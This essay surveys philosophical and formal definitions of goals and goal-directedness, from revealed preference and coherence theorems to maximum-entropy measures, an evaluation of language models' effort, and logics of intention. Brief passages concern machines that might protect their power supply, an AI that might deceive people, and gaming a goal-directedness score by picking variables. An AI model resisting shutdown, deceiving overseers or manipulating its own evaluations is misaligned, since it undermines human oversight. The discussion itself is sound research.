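The theorem starts with preferences, so anyone who uses it to define goals has to say what a preference is. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* compares von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach to Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, which starts from what people choose. On a strict version of that view, preferring tea to coffee just means being disposed to choose tea over coffee. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes decision theory as being as much about beliefs and desires as about choice.

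Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), defines a preference as a person's overall comparative evaluation of the alternatives, which is a state of mind. He argues that choices can't reveal preferences without some assumption about beliefs. For example, Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. An observer who knows she is only asleep, and infers his preferences from his choice alone, would conclude that he would rather die than live with her.

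Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016) that economists can use choices as evidence of preferences without defining preferences as choices. They compare this to physics, where researchers infer electrons from measurements without saying that electrons are nothing but measurements.

Johanna Thoma concedes part of this in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). An economist has to describe Romeo's options as he sees them, which requires saying something about his beliefs. Described this way, his choice was death over life without Juliet, which is unsurprising. But Thoma argues that beliefs are needed only to describe the options, and that an economist can still take "prefers" to be about choice.

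The debate is about which meaning of "prefer" serves economics, so neither side needs to be wrong about the English word. Defining preference as choice is good enough for an economist who wants to use a million supermarket receipts to predict how shoppers will respond to a rise in the price of butter. It is less useful if she wants to know whether an information campaign will persuade people to take a vaccine. People who refuse because they think it doesn't work may change their minds, but those who are afraid of needles probably won't. Under Thoma's version the campaign changes the options, so past refusals alone don't predict what people will do next. The economist needs to know why they refused, and Hausman's definition gives her a reason to find out. The case for defining preference as a state of mind is stronger still in welfare economics, because Romeo's choice is poor evidence of what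 was good for him.

### Every policy maximises something

Another difficulty is how to describe the options. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. He would choose Rome over the mountains, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly.

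Maurice seems to violate transitivity, and anyone who does that can lose money. Suppose he holds a ticket to the mountains and will pay a pound for each swap he prefers. He swaps the mountains for Rome, then Rome for staying at home, then staying at home for the mountains. He now has his original ticket and three pounds less.

Maurice can defend his preferences by counting staying at home as two different outcomes, since it is cowardly when he could have gone to the mountains but not when he could have gone to Rome. His preferences then contain no cycle. But if every change in the circumstances counts as a new outcome, no choices can break the axiom, and any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of a utility function.

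The proof is short. Take any policy *π* that involves no randomness. A complete history of *N* steps lists everything that the agent observes (*x*) and does (*a*):

*τ* = (*x*₁, *a*₁, *x*₂, *a*₂, …, *x*ₙ, *a*ₙ), with *n* = *N*.

1. Let *u*(*τ*) = 1 if every action in *τ* is the one that *π* prescribes at that point, and let *u*(*τ*) = 0 otherwise.
2. An agent that follows *π* can only produce histories of the first sort, whatever its surroundings do. So its expected utility is 1.
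3. No history has a utility above 1, so no policy has an expected utility above 1.
4. Therefore *π* maximises the expected value of *u*.

Any policy that might depart from *π* scores less than 1, so this function picks out exactly what *π* does. For a randomized policy, the function can assign 1 to every history of actions the policy might have taken, but some other policies will then also score 1.

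If having a goal means maximising some utility function over histories, everything has a goal. This includes the thermostat, both before and after it is wired to an air conditioner, and a rat that presses a lever out of habit. Rohin Shah illustrates this with a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the twitches it actually makes and 0 to anything else.

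The function in the proof gives the twitching robot no reason to protect its power supply. If someone pulls the plug and the robot does nothing, as its wiring dictates, every action is still the prescribed one, so the function still assigns that history a utility of 1. A robot that was trying to twitch as much as possible would have such a reason, and Shah agreed that a capable machine of that kind could be dangerous.

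Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because it starts with preferences between lotteries, and these can break the axioms, as the cat's would if it took the chance of cream. Shah's proof starts with behaviour and constructs preferences to fit it. Shah disputed the inference, sometimes drawn from the theorem, that an intelligent machine will maximise a utility function and must therefore pursue goals in the worrying sense.

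One possible reply is that competition will weed out agents like Maurice, who can be talked out of their money. Levine makes a careful version of this argument, in which selection may favour agents that other people can model as maximising something. But Grace points out in an essay for AI Impacts that people often pay to end up where they started. An airline passenger with a return ticket comes back poorer but doesn't feel cheated, because she wanted the trip. Maurice's swaps are a loss only if he cares more about his money and his final ticket than about the swapping. This will often be true of real agents, but it doesn't follow from the axioms.

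### Restrictions that exclude something

Giving an agent a utility function is informative only if the theorist limits which functions count. One way is to let utility depend only on the final state of the world, not on how it came about. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* uses this setting.

Suppose a robot can end up in either of two places, X or Y. From the kitchen it goes to X when it could have gone to Y, and from the hall it goes to Y when it could have gone to X. If utility can depend on the whole history, a utility function can fit this behaviour, because reaching X from the kitchen and reaching X from the hall are different histories. If utility depends only on the final place, the first choice requires *u*(X) ≥ *u*(Y) and the second requires *u*(Y) ≥ *u*(X). Only a function that gives both places the same utility meets both requirements, and it would fit any other behaviour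 equally well. So the theorist should also rule out indifference between all the outcomes. With both restrictions, the definition excludes some behaviour, including this robot's, so the robot doesn't have a goal.

The restriction also excludes some goals that people have. A chess player may want to win without cheating, but the final position on the board can be the same whether she cheated or not. A theorist can add a record of cheating to the description of the state, but adding enough such records amounts to defining utility over whole histories again.

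Another restriction is simplicity. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as maximising expected utility. For the twitching robot, a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter than one that models the whole world and works out which action has the best consequences. A complicated pattern of twitches doesn't make the robot goal-directed either, because the utility function would have to contain the pattern and the program would also need a model of the world. A chess program is different because "it wants to win" is short and accounts for many of its moves.

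The length of a program depends on the programming language, but according to the reply, the lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount. This difference matters less when predicting a chess program's play across millions of possible games than when predicting a mouse's single choice between left and right.

The reply also offers a looser test, under which a system is an agent if a particular observer can best predict it by treating it as a maximiser. Shah answered that this is too broad for identifying dangerous machines, since many people can best predict a harmless laptop by supposing that it wants something. A defender of the test responded that it ought to count mice as agents too, and that nobody should conclude that mice are dangerous. That seems right, but it means that the definition is of limited use for identifying dangerous machines. Another commenter pointed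 out that to find out whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser, one has to work out how it would behave, and someone who knows that can check directly whether it would deceive people.

### Opposite goals, same behaviour

Even a simple utility function over states may not be the only one that fits an agent's behaviour. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what an agent wants from how badly it pursues it. They split a policy into a reward function *R*, which represents the agent's goals, and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into actions. An observer sees only the resulting policy *p*(*R*).

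The mouse that always runs to its cheese shows the trouble. At least three explanations fit everything it does:

- It gives cheese a reward of 1 and no cheese 0, and picks the action with the highest reward.
- It gives cheese a reward of −1 and no cheese 0, and picks the action with the lowest reward.
- It gives everything a reward of 0, and its planner ignores rewards and heads for cheese anyway.

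The mouse's behaviour gives no grounds for rejecting the second explanation, though most people would find it ridiculous. A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out either, since it differs from the first, in effect, only by two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that absurd explanations of this kind are about as simple as the simplest one.

A smoker who keeps smoking may want to smoke, or may want to stop and be unable to. *Policy Alignment* describes the practical problem this ambiguity creates for AI researchers who hope to infer human values from human behaviour. A system that assumes people are rational will treat every mistake as a preference. A system that estimates people's values and their irrationality together can assign them any values at all. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that researchers have to add assumptions about what counts as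 a mistake, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone.

Beliefs cause a similar ambiguity. Levine notes that many combinations of a goal and a model of the world fit the same behaviour. The cat at the empty mousehole may want a mouse and think one is inside, or it may know the hole is empty and like sitting there. An experimenter who knows either what the cat believes or what it wants can often work out the other, but one who knows neither can't be sure of either.

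### A goal as a probability distribution

Alongside utility theory, Levine presents a rival stipulation from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent predicts what it will observe and acts to make the prediction come true. Instead of a utility function, the agent has a goal distribution *g*, which assigns a probability to each possible observation, with high probabilities for those the agent would like to receive. His example is a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is surprising under this distribution, so the creature puts on a coat.

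The surprise of an observation *x* is −log *g*(*x*), which is small for likely observations and large for unlikely ones. Setting *u*(*x*) = log *g*(*x*) turns the goal distribution into a utility function, and choosing the least expected surprise is then the same as choosing the greatest expected utility. Suppose a heating controller has these goals, with natural logarithms:

| Observation | *g* | *u* = log *g* |
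|---|---|---|
| Comfortable room | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Cold room | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| Hot room | 0.05 | −3.00 |

If the agent turns the heating on, the room has a 70% chance of being comfortable and a 30% chance of being hot. The expected utility is 0.7 × (−0.22) + 0.3 × (−3.00), or about −1.05. If it leaves the heating off, the room has a 60% chance of being comfortable and a 40% chance of being cold, and the expected utility is about −0.89. The agent leaves the heating off because that has the higher expected utility.

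Utilities can also be translated into probabilities by raising *e* to each utility and dividing each result by their total. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the three observations become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of these probabilities are the original utilities minus about 2.41, and subtracting the same constant from every utility doesn't change any choice.

These probabilities are an odd and easily misread way to write down a goal. A controller that gives a cold room a probability of 0.15 would still get the highest expected utility from a room that was always comfortable, so the number isn't how often it wants the room to be cold. The definition also restricts utility to observations and adds it up over time. If a mother wants her children to be fed, and would not settle for false reports that they were, her goal fits the definition only if her observations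 would differ between the two cases.

Active inference also adds a term that ordinary utility theory lacks. The agent scores each policy by its expected free energy,

*F*(*π*) = expected surprise − expected information,

and picks a policy with a low score. The information is the amount that the agent expects its next observation to tell it about the hidden state of the world. Formally, it is the mutual information between the two, and the full score adds both terms up over all the time steps.

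Suppose the controller doesn't know whether the boiler is on its normal setting or its high one, and gives the high setting a 30% chance. If it turns the heating on, the room will be comfortable if the setting is normal and hot if it is high, so the controller will learn which it is. The expected information is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or about 0.61. With the heating off, the temperature depends on random draughts, so the controller learns nothing about the boiler. The score is 1.05 − 0.61 = 0.44 with the heating on and 0.89 with it off. The controller chooses the lower score, so it turns the heating on to find out about the boiler.

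An ordinary maximiser would value that information only if it helped with some later decision. Levine describes the extra term as a substitute that takes less computation than working out all those later decisions. The term also helps answer an old objection to the theory, that an agent which only wanted to avoid surprise would shut itself in a dark, quiet room. The other part of the answer is that darkness and silence can be very surprising under a creature's goal distribution.

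With the information term, the scale of the utilities matters because it determines how much comfort the controller will give up to learn something. Multiplying every utility by 5 does not change any choice in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but here it raises the advantage of leaving the heating off from 0.16 to 0.81. That is more than the 0.61 that the information is worth, so the controller leaves the heating off again.

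## Goals as hypotheses that predict behaviour

Every policy maximises some utility function, but most of these functions don't help predict what a system will do next. Several philosophers and AI researchers therefore hold that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it has one helps people predict or explain its behaviour.

An early version of this view appears in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979). McCarthy called it legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something when the statement expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. He called it useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine.

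McCarthy thought that even thermostats can have beliefs. A programmer's blog, *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), lists a thermostat's three beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and its one goal, that the room should be OK. Nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat. McCarthy thought it was easiest to apply to machines that people understand completely but most useful for machines that they don't. A programmer with a program's full listing may still be unable to see what state it is in, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly to help. Talk of beliefs can also speed up repairs. If the heating stays on in a warm room, an engineer who thinks "it believes the room is cold" will check the sensor first.

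McCarthy proposed to define such terms only within an approximate theory. Suppose the dial is at 20, the room is at 19 and the boiler starts. "If the thermostat had wanted 18 degrees, the boiler would have stayed off" is true in a simple theory that divides the device into a belief, a goal and an action, because the goal can be changed without changing the belief. In a full description of the world, somebody would have had to turn the dial, and might also have opened a window, which could have cooled the room enough to start the boiler. McCarthy compared this to two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell but can settle the matter by watching a film of the fall, because they share a theory of skiing.

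McCarthy's approach is closer to explication than to stipulation, because he kept the ordinary words and claimed that they apply. His first condition for applying them can fail. The engineer's neighbour could object that "she wants a warm room" also conveys that she will be uncomfortable without one, which is not true of a thermostat. McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time and refused to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X". That is a fair reply to someone who demands a complete mind, but it doesn't answer the neighbour, who is disputing what "wants" conveys.

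### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting a system's behaviour. In the physical stance, one works from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the design stance, one assumes the system will work as its designer intended. In the intentional stance, one predicts what a system will do by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices (Dennett, quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018).

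They use three of his examples to show when assuming a goal helps predict behaviour. Assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, so physics gives a simpler account. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". Assuming a goal helps with the neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo, as with a chess program, because the goal is much shorter to state than the mechanism.

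Dennett offered a theory of what goals are, which could be wrong, rather than a stipulated definition. He held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way, for people as well as machines. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some writers accept that thermostats behave as if they were agents but deny that they really are. It proposes to study "as-if" agency even if those writers are right, which turns Dennett's theory into something like a stipulation. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) formally define a rational agent with beliefs and goals, but they suspect that different assumptions would lead to other notions of an agent, and they don't claim that all agents have goals.

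Whether a goal hypothesis improves prediction also depends on who is predicting. A being with unlimited computing power could predict a chess player from physics alone, so the intentional stance would never improve its predictions. A measure based on Dennett's idea therefore has to specify which predictions the goal hypothesis must improve on.

Orseau and colleagues compare it with a mechanical hypothesis. They begin by giving "agent" and "device" equal odds and then apply Bayes' rule:

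P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent mostly takes the best route to one of the balloons, while a device reacts to its last move and whatever is in front of it. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it is an agent is over 99%. When it runs in circles, it is almost certainly a device. A triangle that takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counts as an agent, because a device would be unlikely to get there.

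### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues compares the goal hypothesis with random guessing, and gives a degree of goal-directedness, not a probability. One calculates it as follows:

1. Draw a causal model of the situation. Choose which variables are the system's decisions, and choose a utility function *U* that might be its goal.
2. Work out every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, find the most random policy that achieves it, which is the one with the highest entropy. Call this set of policies Π.
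3. Find the policy in Π that best predicts what the system actually does. The measure of prediction is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the system's choices.
4. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

In symbols, the maximum entropy goal-directedness of a policy *π* is

MEG(*π*) = max over *π*′ in Π of E[ Σ ( log *π*′(*D* | *o*) − log(1/*k*) ) ],

where the sum covers every decision *D*, *o* is what the system observes before making it, *k* is the number of options, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows *π*.

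The second step covers every level of skill, so a bad player can still count as trying to win. It uses the most random policy at each level to avoid assuming anything beyond how well the system performs.

Take a mouse that sees cheese on the left or the right and goes to it with probability 0.8. Let *U* be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision like this, the policies in Π have a simple form. The probability of going to the cheese is

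*e*^*β* / (*e*^*β* + *e*^−*β*),

where *β*, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly utility influences the choice. At *β* = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as *β* grows it goes to the cheese more reliably. At *β* = log 2 the formula gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse. The calculation is then:

- The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
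- Random guessing gets log ½ = −0.69.
- The mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always reaches the cheese is perfectly predictable at infinite *β*, so its average log-probability is 0 and its score is 0.69.

Adjusting *β* also keeps the arbitrary scale of the utilities from affecting the score. If *β* were always 1, the perfect mouse would look more goal-directed with utilities of +2 and −2 than with +1 and −1, because its average log-probability would be −0.018 instead of −0.13. When *β* can vary, doubling the utilities halves the best *β* and leaves the score unchanged.

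### Where the score departs from ordinary usage

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs to it. With *β* at minus infinity, the formula predicts every move of the mouse that runs away, so that mouse also scores 0.69. Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed utilities to be multiplied only by positive numbers, but MacDermott and colleagues also allow negative ones, which swap the best outcome with the worst. They explain that the score shows how unlikely it is that the system's results are an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative for anything that does worse than chance, but they leave this out "for simplicity".

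Ordinary speakers would say that the fleeing mouse has a goal, but not that its goal is to get the cheese. This difference could matter in practice, as with the rewired thermostat. Once the room has fallen below 20 degrees, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner at every reading, which is always the worse of its two options. If *U* is higher the closer the room is to 20 degrees, this thermostat gets the same full score as one that still controls a boiler. Adding the minus sign would fix this with little downside.

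The highest possible score also grows with the number of decisions and options. It is log 2, or 0.69, for one choice between two options, and 6.93 for ten such choices. If the 0.8 mouse repeats its task ten times with fresh cheese, it scores 1.93, which is more than a perfect mouse scores by doing the task once. The 0.8 mouse isn't more goal-directed in the everyday sense, but there is more evidence about it, and MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence. Dividing the score by its maximum would give a measure closer to the everyday idea of degree, about 0.28 for the 0.8 mouse however often it repeats the task.

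Policies tend to score lower on goal-directedness when the goal is easy. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a grid with a cliff along one side and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when the goal was two, three and four squares. More policies succeed at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. But an agent can be just as intent on an easy goal as on a hard one, as when someone who wants to sit down walks to the nearest of four chairs.

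### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use "goal-directedness" for something else, although Tom Everitt also worked on the previous measure. They mean a system's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a goal that somebody has given it. Their formula is

GD = (actual − random) / (best − random),

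where "actual" is the system's average result on a task, "random" is the result of choosing actions at random, and "best" is what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. If random building gives 15 centimetres on average, the model's abilities should allow 18, and it actually manages 17, its score is 2/3. A score of 1 means full use of its abilities, even if those abilities are poor.

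It is hard to know what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing each part of the task separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of around 10%. The researchers proceed in three steps:

1. They give the model the sole task of estimating one block's height, and record its errors.
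2. They simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks it thinks are tallest.
3. They compare the simulated towers with those that the model builds when it has the whole task.

In a second task, the model knows the height of each block and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, it also has to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The last task adds measuring the blocks to all of this.

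They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, all since superseded. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Neither did the third task perfectly, but both came close to what their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building when that was all they had to do, but no better than the others at the full task, so their scores were lower.

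The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Except for the Gemini models, they also kept much the same order when tested on whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Losing track in a long conversation didn't fully explain the shortfall, because Gemini models generally did better than on the full task when they were led through the same steps in one conversation.

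In everyday terms, this is closer to effort or diligence than to having a goal. A student who skips his homework to practise the guitar puts little effort into homework, but he still has a goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may measure too few blocks because it is pursuing brevity.

They object that earlier measures, including MacDermott and colleagues', often equate goal-directedness with good performance. This isn't quite fair to MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives the fleeing mouse the maximum score, but the two measures do treat ability differently. The table applies both formulas to the mouse, assuming it can always tell where the cheese is.

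| Mouse | Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Use of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
| Reaches it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches it 20% of the time | 0.19 | −0.6 |
| Always flees | 0.69 | −1 |

If the mouse goes by smell, and smell indicates the correct side only 80% of the time, then the second mouse is doing as well as it can, and the score for using its abilities rises from 0.6 to 1. The other score stays at 0.19 unless the modeller adds a variable for what the mouse smells.

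Later work also distinguishes goals from abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. It therefore tests an agent's abilities before varying its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but was affected by irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

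### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that it can't. They support this with a series of puzzles, mostly about the mouse.

In the first variation, there is no cheese, so the mouse gets the same utility whatever it does. The only policy left in Π is therefore random choice, which scores log ½ − log ½ = 0. MacDermott and colleagues consider this a strength because they think nothing can be goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

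Neither conclusion follows from the score of 0, which means only that the cheese hypothesis predicts these movements no better than chance. It would be odd to report that a pupil who sat an exam with no questions had failed, or that she had got everything right. MacDermott and colleagues say elsewhere that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness, and that is the better reading here. The formula in Everitt and colleagues gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, and this may be a more accurate result than 0.

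Similarly, a cat that always waits at an empty mousehole scores 0 if the modeller treats the hole as empty, but the full 0.69 if the model includes the cat's estimate that a mouse might appear. The second model is more useful for predicting what a cat will do when it doesn't know the hole is empty.

Next, a stone replaces the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard say that since it can't move, its random and optimal behaviour are the same, though they allow that the measure may already deal with this case. It does if the stone has only one option, since log 1 is 0. But suppose a modeller lists three options (left, right and staying put) and the stone always stays put. The most random policy that never gets the cheese stays put half the time and moves away from the cheese the other half. It gives staying put a probability of ½, compared with ⅓ for random guessing, so the stone scores log ½ − log ⅓, or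 about 0.41, and appears to be avoiding the cheese. This is a stronger objection than the one Rajcic and Søgaard make, and the answer must be that a modeller should list only options the system has.

In another variant, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The score is 0 again, because only the random policy is in Π when every policy has the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the rule about unaffected outcomes applies, since one could draw the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility, but drawing them that way doesn't change the score.

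Rajcic and Søgaard argue more convincingly about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be content to have it later. They also ask whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. This is Scheffler's problem of several goals fitting the same behaviour, and one can always create another goal that fits by adding a condition to the description.

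This difficulty arose in the cliff experiment. The policy that was optimal for a goal of four squares scored 18.9 for that goal, but 35.4 when MacDermott and colleagues had a neural network search for the utility function that best predicted the policy. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted it better than the one it was optimal for. As with Scheffler's cat, experiments could narrow the choice of goal but not settle it. The measure can therefore rank the goals that someone thinks of, but it does not identify a single true one.

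Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid. They decide simultaneously and each can observe the other's decision, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculations don't work. If the mice are competing, one might pretend to have lost the scent. Each must then consider what the other expects it to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

However, something can be hard to predict without being subjective, and the weather is an example. Part of the difficulty also comes from the example's unrealistic setup, since a mouse can't see a decision that the other is still making. If each mouse sees only the other's earlier moves, the loop disappears. A modeller could then treat the second mouse's habits as part of the first one's surroundings and calculate a score in the usual way. That score might be a poor guide to how the first mouse would behave against a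 cleverer rival, which is a reason to test the first mouse against several rivals.

This leaves their general conclusion that a score shows only how a system relates to the model used to observe it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further: it treats the intentional stance as optional, says there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

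The score depends on the model, but that doesn't make it subjective. Two people who use the same causal model and utility function for the 0.8 mouse will both get 0.19. Similarly, someone walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Physics has an exact rule for converting one speed into the other, but MacDermott and colleagues prove only a partial equivalent for their measure. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week.

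People can also have good reasons for choosing one model over another. If the mouse always follows an unreliable nose, adding a variable for what it smells raises the mouse's score from 0.19 to 0.69. Which model is better depends partly on whether the nose is unreliable, which an experimenter can test. In 1979, McCarthy distinguished internal questions, which have definite answers within a theory, from the external question of whether the theory as a whole is justified. People can agree on the answers to internal questions even if they disagree about whether the theory is justified.

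Orseau and colleagues' probability is more openly subjective, since it depends on the observer's starting odds and on which goals the observer considers. For example, their triangle counts as a device when it follows the walls, but the only goals they considered were the four balloons.

Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that no single number measures how goal-directed a system is independently of the choice of variables. They don't reject the measures altogether, but mainly ask people who use them to state their assumptions. This is sensible, because the choice of variables is easy to abuse. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the target is its own actions. A company that wanted a low score for its AI system could pick a target the system can't affect. A regulator who asks for such a score should choose the variables before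 the company runs the test.

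## Goals as chosen futures and internal representations

Under a measure based on prediction, a goal is an observer's hypothesis about a system. Other theorists place the goal in the agent itself, either as a choice among the futures it believes possible or as a part of its workings that a researcher might find. The idea of a goal as a chosen future comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), who wrote *Intention is Choice with Commitment* to develop a logic that would serve as a specification for artificial agents and an approximate theory of human action. One surprising consequence is that someone who goes to the dentist for a filling and expects it to hurt has pain as a goal, because the future they choose includes the pain.

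The logic describes an agent by two sets of futures, where a future is a complete course of events. The set B contains every future the agent believes possible, and the set C contains the ones it has chosen.

- **BEL(*p*):** the agent believes *p* if *p* is true in every future in B.
- **GOAL(*p*):** the agent has *p* as a goal if *p* is true in every future in C.

Every future in C must also be in B. Cohen and Levesque call this property realism, as Rao and Georgeff explain in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991). Realism stops an agent from adopting goals she thinks she can't achieve.

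Suppose a patient believes that three futures are possible and chooses the two in which she gets a filling, because she wants the filling but doesn't mind which day she has it.

| Future | Chosen? | Tooth filled? | Pain? | Sun rises tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Appointment on Tuesday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Appointment on Friday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. No appointment | No | No | No | Yes |

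The filling is her goal because it happens in both chosen futures, but having it on Tuesday isn't, because that happens in only one. She is also in pain in both, so pain is a goal too. She can't avoid this by choosing a fourth future with a painless filling, since she doesn't believe there is one. The sunrise is also her goal, and so is anything else she thinks is bound to happen. Whatever is true throughout B is true throughout C, so BEL(*p*) always implies GOAL(*p*).

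Cohen and Levesque use "goal" and "choice" for the same thing, which makes the result about pain less strange. The patient has settled for futures that all contain pain, and in that sense she has chosen it along with the filling. Calling the sunrise her goal is harder to defend, because nobody would say that she chose it. But Cohen and Levesque were trying to analyse intention, and GOAL was one of the concepts they used to define it. They accepted an odd meaning for GOAL so that their definition of intention would come closer to ordinary usage.

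In particular, they didn't want a patient to count as intending every side effect she foresees. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the "side effect or package deal problem". To deal with it, Cohen and Levesque defined a persistent goal. The patient has *p* as a persistent goal if:

1. she believes that *p* is not true now;
2. *p* comes true later in every future she has chosen; and
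3. this remains so until she believes either that *p* has come true or that it never will.

Suppose the dentist offers her an anaesthetic she had never heard of. She now believes a painless filling is possible, and she chooses it. She has dropped pain from her chosen futures, although it hasn't happened and she doesn't think it impossible. Pain therefore fails the third condition, while the filling still passes.

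Cohen and Levesque then defined intending an action as a special kind of persistent goal. As *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) puts it, the agent must be committed to believing that she will carry out the action, right up until she does. The belief matters because people sometimes do things by accident. If the patient means to ring the dentist but dials the number by sitting on her phone, she hasn't done what she intended.

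Whether the repair works depends on what happens at the dentist's. If nobody offers an anaesthetic, and the patient keeps expecting pain until she feels it, then pain meets all three conditions. It would be strange if her aims on Monday depended on whether the dentist had an anaesthetic on Tuesday. Rao and Georgeff wanted to keep side effects out of an agent's goals and intentions "no matter how persistent are the agent's beliefs".

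The definition handles the cat at the empty mousehole. No mouse needs to exist, as long as the cat believes that one may come and has chosen futures in which it catches it. The third condition also allows the cat to give up once it believes that no mouse will appear, but it doesn't cover a cat that leaves because somebody has opened a tin of tuna. Cohen and Levesque allowed for this with a weaker form of commitment, which an agent may also drop when some other specified condition holds. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* notes that they did not analyse these other reasons further, and that later logics treated intention as a basic concept instead of defining it in this way.

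### Futures that branch

Rao and Georgeff's logic was one of these. They replaced each line of events with a tree whose branches represent the choices open to the agent. The agent has three sets of trees, for her beliefs, goals and intentions. Every belief tree must have a corresponding goal tree that could be made by cutting branches off it, and intention trees are related to goal trees in the same way. But there may be goal trees that don't match any belief tree, and this is how Rao and Georgeff keep pain out of the patient's goals.

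Suppose she has one belief tree with two branches. In one she has the filling and it hurts, and in the other she has no filling. Her first goal tree keeps only the branch with the painful filling. Her second contains a painless filling, which matches neither branch of her belief tree. The filling is a goal because it happens in both goal trees, but the pain is not, because it happens in only one. This result holds no matter how long she continues to believe that fillings hurt.

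However, the logic permits the second tree but doesn't require it. A modeller would leave it out for a patient who had the same tooth and the same beliefs but wanted pain. So the modeller has to know whether a patient wants pain before drawing the trees. Cohen and Levesque's definition gives an answer that most people would reject, but at least that answer follows from the agent's choices and beliefs.

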